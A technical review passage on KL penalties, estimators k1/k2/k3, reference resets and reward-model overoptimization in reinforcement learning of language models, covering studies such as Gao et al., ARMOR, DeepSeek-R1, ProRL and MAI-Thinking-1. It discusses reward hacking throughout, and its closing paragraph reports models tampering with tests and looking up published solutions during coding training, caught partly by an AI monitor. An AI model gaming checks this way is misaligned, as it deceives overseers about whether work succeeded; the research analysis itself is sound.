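Experiments have found that a penalty toward a reference policy can fail because its formula mismeasures the distance from that policy, or because limiting the distance doesn't protect what matters. On a summarization task, a penalty computed on a fixed dataset tracked KL divergence only while the policy stayed near the reference. Of four ways to use the KL estimators k1 and k3, two made training on mathematics unstable. In tests with a known true reward, a KL penalty had mostly the same effect as stopping training earlier. In a 2026 study of mathematical reasoning, weak penalties failed to prevent a decline, and a strong one prevented learning.

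### A dataset penalty compared with KL divergence

Tang and colleagues tested the squared penalty in offline preference losses on a public summarization dataset with human preference labels. They started each run at the reference policy, trained it with IPO's loss at a single value of $\beta$, and recorded both the penalty on the dataset and a sample-based estimate of the KL divergence. When $\beta$ was large, the penalty was strong enough to keep the policy close to the reference. It stayed low and rose together with the KL divergence, so it was a good substitute in those runs. When $\beta$ was small, the penalty grew quickly and no longer reliably indicated the KL divergence.

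They also remark that, even where the two quantities agree, KL divergence varies by an order of magnitude more than the penalty. Their figures don't support this. KL divergence goes from $10^{-0.5}$ to $10^{1.5}$ (about 0.3 to 32) and the penalty from $10^{-1.5}$ to $10^{0.5}$ (about 0.03 to 3.2), so both ranges span a factor of 100. KL divergence is about ten times the penalty at both ends, but a trainer could offset a constant factor by changing $\beta$. This ratio doesn't show that small changes in the penalty cause disproportionate changes in KL divergence.

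The factor of ten suggests that the dataset misses much of the drift. Near the reference, KL divergence is about half the variance of $\log u$, where $u$ is the policy-to-reference ratio. For pairs sampled from the policy, the penalty would equal the variance, or about twice the KL divergence. If both figures are totals for whole summaries, the penalty on the dataset was about 20 times smaller than this value. One possible reason is that training changed the probabilities of both summaries in a pair by similar factors, which this penalty doesn't measure.

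Other losses behaved much like IPO, although KL divergence varied slightly more with DPO. The evidence comes from one task and fairly small models. The paper also gives two sizes for its "Large" model, 700 million and 110 million parameters, and two run lengths, 20,000 and 200,000 steps.

### Four placements of k1 and k3

Shah and colleagues compared KL estimators in online training, where the policy generates its own data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. The reference was the initial model, responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and $\beta$ was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. All the data were fresh, so the table's second column follows directly from the gradient analysis.

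| Estimator and placement | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct gradient for whole responses | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No restraint, only noise | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Pushes down responses that are already too rare | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1, while Qwen tolerated the noise somewhat better. When training stayed stable, Qwen did about as well as with no penalty, as expected.

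Of the two stable placements, k1 in the reward produced higher scores than k3 in the loss for both models. After 250 steps with $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on less familiar college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gain was larger on the more familiar mathematics tests, at 16%, than on the science questions, at 4%.

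To try to explain the gap in scores, Shah and colleagues measured entropy and forward KL from the reference. Forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as theory predicts, and entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward, but they concluded that neither difference directly explains the gap. In a further 150-step test, they put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. This also beat k3 in the loss alone, whether the estimator was k1 or k3.

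The comparison between k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss changes two things at once, though. In the loss, k3 has an incorrect coefficient at each token and also leaves out how an early token affects later divergence. Testing k2 in the loss, which has the correct coefficient but also leaves out later divergence, would have separated these effects.

The two penalties may also differ in strength at the same $\beta$, which matters because smaller values of $\beta$ gave better scores with both. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the model did best with no penalty. These experiments therefore mostly measure how much each penalty reduces performance, and they provide little evidence about how well it protects behaviour that the checker ignores.

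A penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the data lag behind the policy. Shah and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for up to 350 steps, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly the number of updates the data may lag). With $\beta = 0.005$, either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept training stable. Training did not stay stable with k1 in the loss, with k3 in the reward, or with no penalty. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at level 10, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test.

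The penalty limits the policy's distance from the initial model rather than from the rollout policy. It may still have helped, because keeping every copy of the policy close to one fixed model also keeps the copies close to each other.

### Why k3 in the loss stayed stable

The stability of k3 in the loss can be consistent with the warning that its gradient is accurate only near the reference, because a run of 250 steps with a small learning rate and a fairly strong penalty probably kept most token probabilities close to their reference values. Shah and colleagues don't report the token-level ratios, so readers can't tell how often the policy reached the region where k3's gradient is inaccurate.

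The experiment was also unlikely to reveal k3's main weakness, which is its weak pull on responses the policy gives much more often than the reference model does. A weak pull lets the policy move further toward whatever the scorer rewards, but it doesn't make training crash. When the scorer is a program that checks answers against known solutions, moving further is mostly harmless, and the runs with smaller $\beta$ did better. The weakness would matter more with a flawed reward model.

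k3's excessive pull on tokens that have become rare can cause instability, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported. Still, Shah and colleagues' result rules out one strong claim, that k3 in the loss is unstable in general. A better test of its behaviour at a distance would last thousands of steps, use a reward with a known flaw, and record the largest and smallest token ratios.

### Optimizing against a known true reward

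Such a test needs a measure of true quality, and human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the *gold* reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Finally, they optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

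They compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are different for each method. Roughly, $a$ measures the initial gain, and $b$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors take over. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

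| Method | Peak at $d$ | Gold gain at the peak | KL divergence where the gain is back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $a/2b$ | $a^2/4b$ | 4 times the peak's |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | 7.4 times the peak's |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at the initial policy, so it can't hold near that point. It therefore complements the square-root law rather than replacing it.

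Without a penalty, KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of PPO steps, as it would if small updates kept pointing in the same direction.

Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of different strengths. At any given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one, but its gold score was no better. A stronger penalty made the gold score settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

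If the result holds, it limits how much a more accurate penalty can help. The penalty can keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference model, but that policy would be no better than one from an unpenalized run stopped at the same distance. Controlling the distance is still useful, because outside an experiment nobody can see the gold score and stop at its peak. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy but doesn't fix the proxy.

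Gao and colleagues point out that PPO's limit on how far each update moves the policy from the rollout policy also slows the growth of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

### Newer tests of over-optimization

Offline losses also lead to over-optimization. Tang and colleagues relabeled their summarization data with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model, then trained policies with six losses and many values of $\beta$. For every loss, the gold win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and the peaks had similar win rates and KL divergences. The losses reached these peaks at different values of $\beta$, about 1 for IPO and about 10 for DPO. The expansion around the reference predicts a difference in this direction, but only by a factor of two.

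*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits results from DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence.

The right penalty strength can differ from model to model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a search over values of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.2 for two of its four policies. The coefficients chosen for the four ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. All four are positive, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues, because a penalty can help in a run of fixed length just by stopping the policy sooner.

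How far a policy can safely go also depends on how much data the proxy had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min(K, \log M)}.$$

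The part with $K$ is the square-root law. The part with $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. KL divergence beyond about $\log M$ therefore can't increase true reward further. To double the useful KL divergence, a trainer would have to square the number of comparisons.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold gain was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy under best-of-$n$ sampling. A fit in $\log M$ did almost as well in that case, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, but the advantage of the square root was clearer for the larger proxies. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons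 raises it by only 40%.

Instead of training policies, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model, which limits best-of-$n$ to a KL divergence of about 8 nats. Their theory also assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the data, whereas a real reward model generalizes, sometimes wrongly. The formula is more useful as evidence of how slowly extra data helps than as a rule for setting the KL limit of a long run.

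### Refreshing the reward model and the reference

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model between rounds on new comparisons of the current policy's responses. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

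At a fixed total distance, a second round adds $0.69\,bd$, a third $0.41\,bd$, and a fourth $0.29\,bd$. This prediction assumes that $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ adds up across rounds, as it would for normal distributions whose means keep moving in one direction.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each round used new preference labels for 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 PPO steps, and most settings had eight random seeds. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but hadn't disappeared after the fourth. For most methods, the gains became smaller after the third round, which at least loosely fits the logarithm in the prediction. Training each reward model on all the preference data so far worked much better than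 using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample.

Restarting each round from the supervised model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from over-optimization in that round. For these policies, the KL penalty uses the new starting policy as its reference, so nothing pulls the policy back toward its state before over-optimization. The penalty was extremely weak in any case. With $\beta = 0.0001$, a KL divergence of 100 nats reduces the reward by only 0.01, so the improvement came mainly from fresh data.

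Resetting the reference can help even without new labels. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets beat a fixed reference in RLHF, even when the fixed reference was paired with a smaller $\beta$ from the start. Another baseline kept the original reference but divided $\beta$ by $i$ in phase $i$, which in theory has the same end point as the resets. It did better than a constant $\beta$ but worse than the resets.

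The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model worked well in the previous phase. The policy's path through training therefore matters, as well as its theoretical end point.

### When neither a weak nor a strong penalty works

Replacing the reward model with an answer checker doesn't remove the problem entirely. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clip limit and no KL penalty. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, peaked around step 140 and then fell. The checker applied the same standard to both sets of problems, so the policy must have learned something that helped on the training problems but didn't generalize.

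They then restarted from the best checkpoint and used it as the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell eventually, though later than without a penalty. With $\beta = 1$, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. They didn't report any value between 0.1 and 1, so a value in that range may be a useful compromise. A penalty toward the original pretrained model made performance deteriorate quickly.

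This pattern appeared with both k2 and k3 in the loss. k2 has the correct coefficient at each token on fresh data, and the policy began each of these runs exactly at the reference. The error in k3's coefficient is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and a more accurate token-level penalty would probably have failed as well.

Huang and colleagues (not the team behind the chi-squared penalty) blame the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL heavily penalizes answers that the reference would rarely give, but barely penalizes abandoning answers that it often gives. Suppose the reference uses two valid methods equally often, and the policy comes to use one of them 99.9% of the time. The reverse KL is then only 0.69 nats, and it would stay at about that level even if the second method disappeared. The forward KL is 2.8 nats and grows without limit as the second method becomes rarer. They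 found that, after 100 steps of continued training, a larger $\beta$ had sharply reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL.

This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. k3 in the loss already penalizes forward KL at each token, and it kept forward KL lower in Shah and colleagues' runs. If accuracy fell only because the policy lost methods, k3 should have protected accuracy better than k2, but both failed in the same way. This may be because k3 applies forward KL only in contexts the policy itself reaches, so it doesn't directly affect the later steps of a method the policy has abandoned. A more direct test would add a forward-KL penalty on complete answers from the reference model.

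### Training on the reference's own answers

The proposed remedy, ARMOR, adds correct answers from the reference policy to the training data. For each problem, the reference policy makes four attempts, and the trainer adds one correct attempt, the *anchor*, to 15 answers from the current policy. Generating the four attempts increases the compute used for sampling by about 25%.

The anchor pushes the policy harder toward the reference's answer on problems that the policy now mostly fails. If only one of the policy's 15 answers is correct, the anchor is one of two correct answers out of 16, and its advantage is 2.6. If 14 are correct, its advantage is 0.26, about a tenth as large. But the method skips problems on which all of the policy's answers are wrong, so it can't directly restore a solution that has disappeared.

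ARMOR also replaces the importance ratio with one for a mixture of the policy and the reference:

$$\rho^{\text{mix}} = \frac{\alpha\,\pi_\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\alpha\,\pi_{\text{rollout}} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

In the Qwen2.5 runs, $\alpha$ was 15/16, which matches the share of the policy's own answers. The mixture widens the clip range most for tokens that the policy has almost stopped using but the reference still uses. For a token with probability 0.01 under the rollout policy and 0.5 under the reference, DAPO's clip allows a rise to 0.0128. The mixture allows a rise to 0.022, which makes old behaviour easier to recover. But the policy can also discard that behaviour faster, because the mixture lets the token fall to 0.0013 instead of 0.008.

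The table gives accuracy in percent before and after continued training with ARMOR. QAE is another training method that sets its baseline from a quantile of the group's rewards.

| Model and first method | Steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC mathematics | GPQA science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 140 + 200 | 37.1 → 43.0 | 15.2 → 18.1 | 69.4 → 76.1 | 38.3 → 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 230 + 240 | 39.8 → 41.6 | 16.0 → 16.2 | 73.5 → 76.6 | 40.8 → 39.0 |
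| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 70 + 220 | 37.0 → 48.1 | 28.1 → 34.5 | 71.7 → 80.4 | 49.9 → 56.3 |

Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, so the gains in that column are somewhat inflated. The other mathematics tests also improved, though AIME 2025 barely did after QAE. Most of the improvement came from solving problems more reliably. In the first row, average mathematics accuracy rose by 5.2 points, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose by only 1.8 points.

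With the mixture ratio alone, accuracy reached a higher peak than with DAPO but then collapsed. With anchors alone, training stayed stable, but accuracy levelled off lower than with both. Widening DAPO's clip range by a fixed amount did not produce the same gain. Starting from a checkpoint that had already declined also worked, although the final accuracy was lower.

The reference needed to be updated, but not at every step throughout training. On Qwen2.5, resetting it every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher accuracy than keeping it fixed. On Qwen3, resetting it at every step brought fast early gains, followed by a decline. Freezing the reference after 110 or 180 steps avoided that decline. All the checkpoints in the table come from before step 500, so it isn't clear whether a frozen reference would eventually limit the policy's improvement, or whether repeated resets would let old solutions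 disappear over thousands of steps.

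## Reports from long training runs

Developers who have run reinforcement learning for thousands of steps have mostly either replaced the reference policy repeatedly or dropped the KL penalty. Those who kept a penalty made it very weak, so the two choices differ less in practice than they seem to. Several long runs still became unstable. Developers describe remedies that include restarting the optimizer, adjusting the clip range, reducing numerical mismatch and training an older checkpoint on the run's outputs.

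### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a 10,400-step run in which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, directly from a pretrained model, with rewards for correct answers and formatting. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek counts each gradient update on 512 responses as a step. The rollout policy generated 8,192 responses at a time, enough for 16 updates, so the run had 650 rounds of fresh data, with a new reference policy after every 25 rounds. The policy trained on about 5.3 million responses, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT's did.

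According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek chose the schedule to balance room for exploration against stability, since the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps. Also according to the supplement, DeepSeek preferred a penalty in the loss because a penalty in the reward adds up over the whole response, which may discourage long reasoning.

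A coefficient of 0.001 is weak even without resets. GRPO scales advantages to a typical magnitude of about 1. If the trainer applies k3 token by token, k3's own coefficient never exceeds 1 for a token that has become more common, so the penalty can offset at most a thousandth of a typical advantage. For a token that has become rarer, the penalty matches a typical advantage only when the token is about 1,000 times less likely than under the reference. The penalty therefore could not have done much to stop new behaviour from spreading, though it may have kept some old behaviour from disappearing completely.

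For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The reinforcement learning that followed used the same KL coefficient and reference schedule, but a clip range of 10 instead of the usual 0.2. If applied to single tokens, this range sets limits of −9 and 11 on the probability ratio. Because the ratio can't be negative, clipping would never block an update that lowers a token's probability, the kind that Qi and colleagues found most damaging.

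The published formula uses the ratio for a whole response, which would make the limit strict. A 10,000-token response reaches this limit, a ratio of 11, when its log-ratio averages 0.00024 per token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, lower clip values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher ones could make training unstable.

The KL penalty did not keep R1-Zero from mixing languages within a response. Resetting the reference model may have made this harder to prevent, because once the policy mixes languages, the next reference does too. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test of about 5,000 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, reported in the *Nature* supplement, language consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it, though the reward slightly reduced coding performance.

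DeepSeek was more cautious with learned reward models. R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The supplement shows an example in which the reward rises for about 700 steps while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, falls. DeepSeek limited over-optimization mainly by training against the reward model for fewer steps, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping earlier.

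Some of R1-Zero's behaviour appeared only late in the run. The word "wait", which often marks the model reconsidering its reasoning, was almost absent at first and occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000. Its use rose sharply after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length. A 3,000-step test would have missed this change, and could also miss a harmful one.

### What happened when NVIDIA extended a run

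NVIDIA studied long runs in its ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating R1. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight training runs in sequence, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.4.

The first run became unstable near its end. When the team simply extended it, the validation score on Codeforces dropped sharply. In other cases, scores stopped improving and the KL divergence from the reference jumped. The team responded with a *hard reset*, which resets the reference and also clears the optimizer's running averages. After a hard reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores rose again.

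This is direct evidence that an interruption can rescue a long run, but it doesn't show that the new reference was responsible. Clearing the optimizer may have helped by itself. If the second run started from a checkpoint saved before the drop, that would also explain part of the recovery. The penalty was also so weak that changing the reference would barely alter the gradient for most tokens.

According to *Scaling Up RL*, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy updates. The logged loss is a poor way to check for this, because advantages average zero within each group, so the rest of GRPO's loss is close to zero at the start of a batch. A tiny KL term can then make up most of the loss without contributing most of the gradient.

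A few tokens could also have caused the KL spikes. With k3, a single token that is 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference adds almost 10,000 to the KL estimate. At a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty's pull on that token is about as strong as a typical advantage. A reset would remove this pull immediately, so it could have helped even though the penalty had little effect on other tokens.

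During the third run, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team then penalized responses that did not end properly, which modestly reduced response length.

The team also compared ways to prevent entropy collapse. Plain GRPO lost entropy quickly, while adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 slowed the decline. Most tokens hardly change the chance of a correct answer, so their average advantage is much closer to 0 than to 1, and even a small, steady pull can matter. Raising the upper clip limit also preserved entropy, as did an entropy bonus that switched on and off to keep entropy at a target level.

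*Scaling Up RL* mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but a later NVIDIA post gives 2,000 steps for the first version of ProRL. The smaller number is much more plausible because the training took about 500 hours (16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs). Even 100,000 steps in that time would leave about 18 seconds per step to generate responses of up to 8,000 tokens, score them and update the policy.

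### Which KL estimator ProRL used

Accounts of ProRL's KL estimator differ because NVIDIA changed it. *Scaling Up RL* gives the formula for k3, and Wang and colleagues list the same gradient coefficient for the first version of ProRL as for GRPO, which means k3 in the loss. NVIDIA's later post, *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, specifies k2.

The second version limits the log-ratio before squaring it:

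$$\tfrac12\,\ell^2, \qquad \ell = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\,-10,\,10\right).$$

This formula, presumably through a misprint, has the rollout policy where the current policy should be. The trainer treats the rollout policy's probabilities as constants, so the penalty as printed would have no gradient. With the current policy in its place, k2 has the correct coefficient for each token on fresh data, as long as the log-ratio stays between −10 and 10. Outside that range the gradient is zero. This prevents the huge updates that k3 can cause, but it also means the penalty no longer restrains the tokens that have drifted furthest, those that have become more than about 22,000 times more or less likely than under the reference.

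ProRL v2 ran for more than 3,000 steps. NVIDIA replaced the reference policy every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence jumped or validation scores stalled, but did not clear the optimizer state. Scores kept improving, so clearing it at each replacement may not be necessary. But ProRL v2 also changed the advantage calculation, the clip range and the length penalty, and no comparison isolates the effect of switching from the k3 to the k2 KL estimator.

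### When resets stopped helping

Resets did not keep ProRL improving indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* compares two continuations of training from the 3,000-step checkpoint, one with ProRL's 16 responses per problem and the other with 512. The table gives benchmark scores in percent.

| Training after step 3,000 | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
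|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 responses, 535 steps | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 responses, 134 steps | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 responses, 419 steps | 394 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

The runs in the two middle rows make the fairest comparison because they took similar amounts of time on the same 64 GPUs. The run with larger groups scored higher on all three benchmarks, but by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. The 16-response continuation reached 62.1 on puzzles and then fell back, which the post describes as degradation, but it still ended slightly above its starting point.

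Both continuations started from identical weights, so this comparison is better controlled than most in this literature. The result suggests that noisy updates caused at least part of the plateau. With 16 responses per problem, chance has a large effect on which behaviour an update reinforces, and neither a KL penalty nor a reference reset removes that noise.

### Runs without a KL penalty

*DAPO* (2025) helped popularize training without a reference policy. It argued that a KL penalty in RLHF is meant to align a model without moving it far from where it started. A model that learns long reasoning can move far from that point anyway, so the paper treated the restriction as unnecessary. The reward came from a program that checked the final answer, not from a learned reward model.

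The argument is reasonable if the only goal is a higher score on problems with checkable answers, but the distance could still harm behaviour that the checker doesn't test. The team raised the 2024 AIME score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 30% with basic GRPO to 50% by adding several techniques one at a time. Removing the penalty was not one of the steps in that comparison, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

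DeepSeek trained the same pretrained model with a KL coefficient of 0.001, replacing the reference model every 400 steps, and reached a score of 47%. DAPO reached 50% in half as many steps. The training recipes also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty, but the DeepSeek result shows that a weak penalty with resets can allow nearly as much progress.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's first reasoning models, gives a more practical reason for dropping the KL penalty. With GRPO, the policy moved far from the reference despite the penalty, and Mistral decided that keeping a copy of the reference wasn't worth the compute. That makes sense at the small coefficients common in reasoning runs, since a large enough penalty would keep the policy close to the reference. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing the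 KL term.

Mistral instead adjusted the upper clip limit between 1.26 and 1.28 during training to keep entropy stable. The generating machines loaded new weights without stopping, so several successive policies, rather than a single rollout policy, could contribute to one response. The machines also kept intermediate results that older weights had computed for earlier tokens, and Mistral found it unnecessary to recompute them.

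*Scaling Up RL* argues, in reply to those who dropped the penalty, that the case for removing it often applies to pretrained models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas the paper's own model already wrote coherent reasoning. The distinction is sensible, because staying close to a good reasoner is more useful than staying close to one that has not learned to reason. It also fits Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, in which a penalty toward the pretrained model did more harm than one toward a trained checkpoint.

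But the distinction doesn't always hold. Mistral fine-tuned Magistral Small on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning and still used no KL penalty. So a model that can already reason may not need the penalty, though it might still have helped Magistral Small.

Kimi's developers appear to have dropped their k2 penalty over time. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes an early Kimi recipe that used the penalty and trained 72-billion-parameter models stably. According to Lambert, more recent Kimi models were trained without it.

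### MAI-Thinking-1: entropy control and outer clipping

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, gives an unusually full account of long runs without a KL penalty. The published objective has no KL term, and the list of hyperparameters has no KL coefficient. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Training started from a model that had never seen reasoning traces, and runs lasted thousands of steps.

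The main restraint is a clip range that changes with the policy's entropy. For each token, the importance ratio may lie between

$$1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}+k.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the range starts at 0.4 to 2.5, far wider than the usual 0.8 to 1.2. After every step, the trainer compares the policy's entropy with a target of 0.3 nats per token. If entropy is too low, the trainer raises $k$ by 0.25, which raises the upper limit and tends to raise entropy. If entropy is too high, it lowers $k$ by the same amount. The upper limit is 5 at the maximum $k$ of 2.5. This adjustment automates what Mistral did by hand, and the team found it worked better than an entropy bonus in the objective.

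A policy can move far from the initial model while its entropy stays stable. It could replace all its behaviours with equally varied new ones and keep its entropy at 0.3. The controller protects the policy's ability to explore, but not any particular behaviour.

Although the lower limit is loose, it stops an update from pushing a token's probability further down once it has fallen from 0.9 to 0.36. That drop of 0.54 is close to the limit of 0.5 that prevented collapse in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Microsoft AI's range may therefore be wide enough to speed up learning while still blocking many of the most damaging updates.

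In these runs, large ratios that ordinary clipping doesn't limit sometimes caused huge spikes in the gradient. The team added an *outer clip* that limits every ratio to 50, so tokens above that limit no longer contribute a gradient. Even a ratio of 49 still has its full effect.

### Foreign words and numerical mismatch

As Microsoft AI allowed longer responses, the model began inserting foreign-language words into its reasoning. These words coincided with spikes in the mismatch between the generating and training programs, and training eventually became unstable. The team added a reward for reasoning in English that falls by 0.0025 for each non-English word, up to 200 words.

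*Top-p sampling* at 0.97, which restricts the sampler to the most likely tokens that together make up 97% of the probability, worked about as well at preventing isolated foreign words. So the foreign words may have come from sampling very unlikely tokens, to which the two programs can assign very different probabilities. The training program has to exclude the same tokens as the sampler, or training could diverge within a few steps.

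The team reduced mismatch further by using the same 16-bit number format in both programs and reusing the sampler's choice of subnetworks. Old data remained a problem. The generating machines received new weights after every five gradient steps, and the trainer discarded responses more than 40 gradient steps old. The longest responses, usually to the hardest problems, were the most out of date, so the team lowered the learning rate by 10% at longer lengths.

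### Restarting from the run's own outputs

Some runs still collapsed, especially early in the project. Microsoft AI recovered by *self-distillation*. The team collected about a million successful reasoning traces from the run, used them to fine-tune a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, and resumed reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. It used the same method to carry progress over to newer pretrained models.

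Restarting from a checkpoint saved shortly before a collapse often failed, because the weights had already become unstable many steps before scores dropped. Moalla and colleagues saw something similar in game-playing networks, which had lost much of their ability to learn by the time they collapsed. The Microsoft team attributes its own collapses to small numerical discrepancies that accumulated during training. It does not publish measurements of the damage, so it is unclear how early a developer could have detected it.

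Self-distillation starts from older weights and trains them to reproduce the behaviour in the traces, whereas a reference reset keeps the current weights. Self-distillation could therefore undo damage that doesn't appear in the traces, but the model can also lose abilities that the traces don't exercise. The team found that the model could lose the ability to handle long contexts when the traces came from runs with shorter limits, so they mixed in data from earlier training.

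Traces from several strong checkpoints worked better than traces from the final checkpoint alone, possibly because they were more varied. Using far more than a million traces risked narrowing the model's outputs and leaving little room for exploration. The team could also filter out traces that showed reward hacking, though a filter removes only the hacking it detects.

Between R1's two main stages of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek similarly fine-tuned the original pretrained model again, using good responses it had selected and other data. Neither finished model therefore came from one continuous run of reinforcement learning, so how far the weights moved during one stage is weak evidence about the released model.

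### Rewards and reasoning traces in MAI-Thinking-1

Without a KL penalty, the reward and the training environment had to prevent more of the unwanted behaviour. During coding tasks, models searched the internet for the published solution, looked for it in the project's version history, or tampered with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted network access, removed later changes from the version history, and restored the test files before grading. Some forms of tampering were hard to prevent, so an AI monitor checked for remaining cases.

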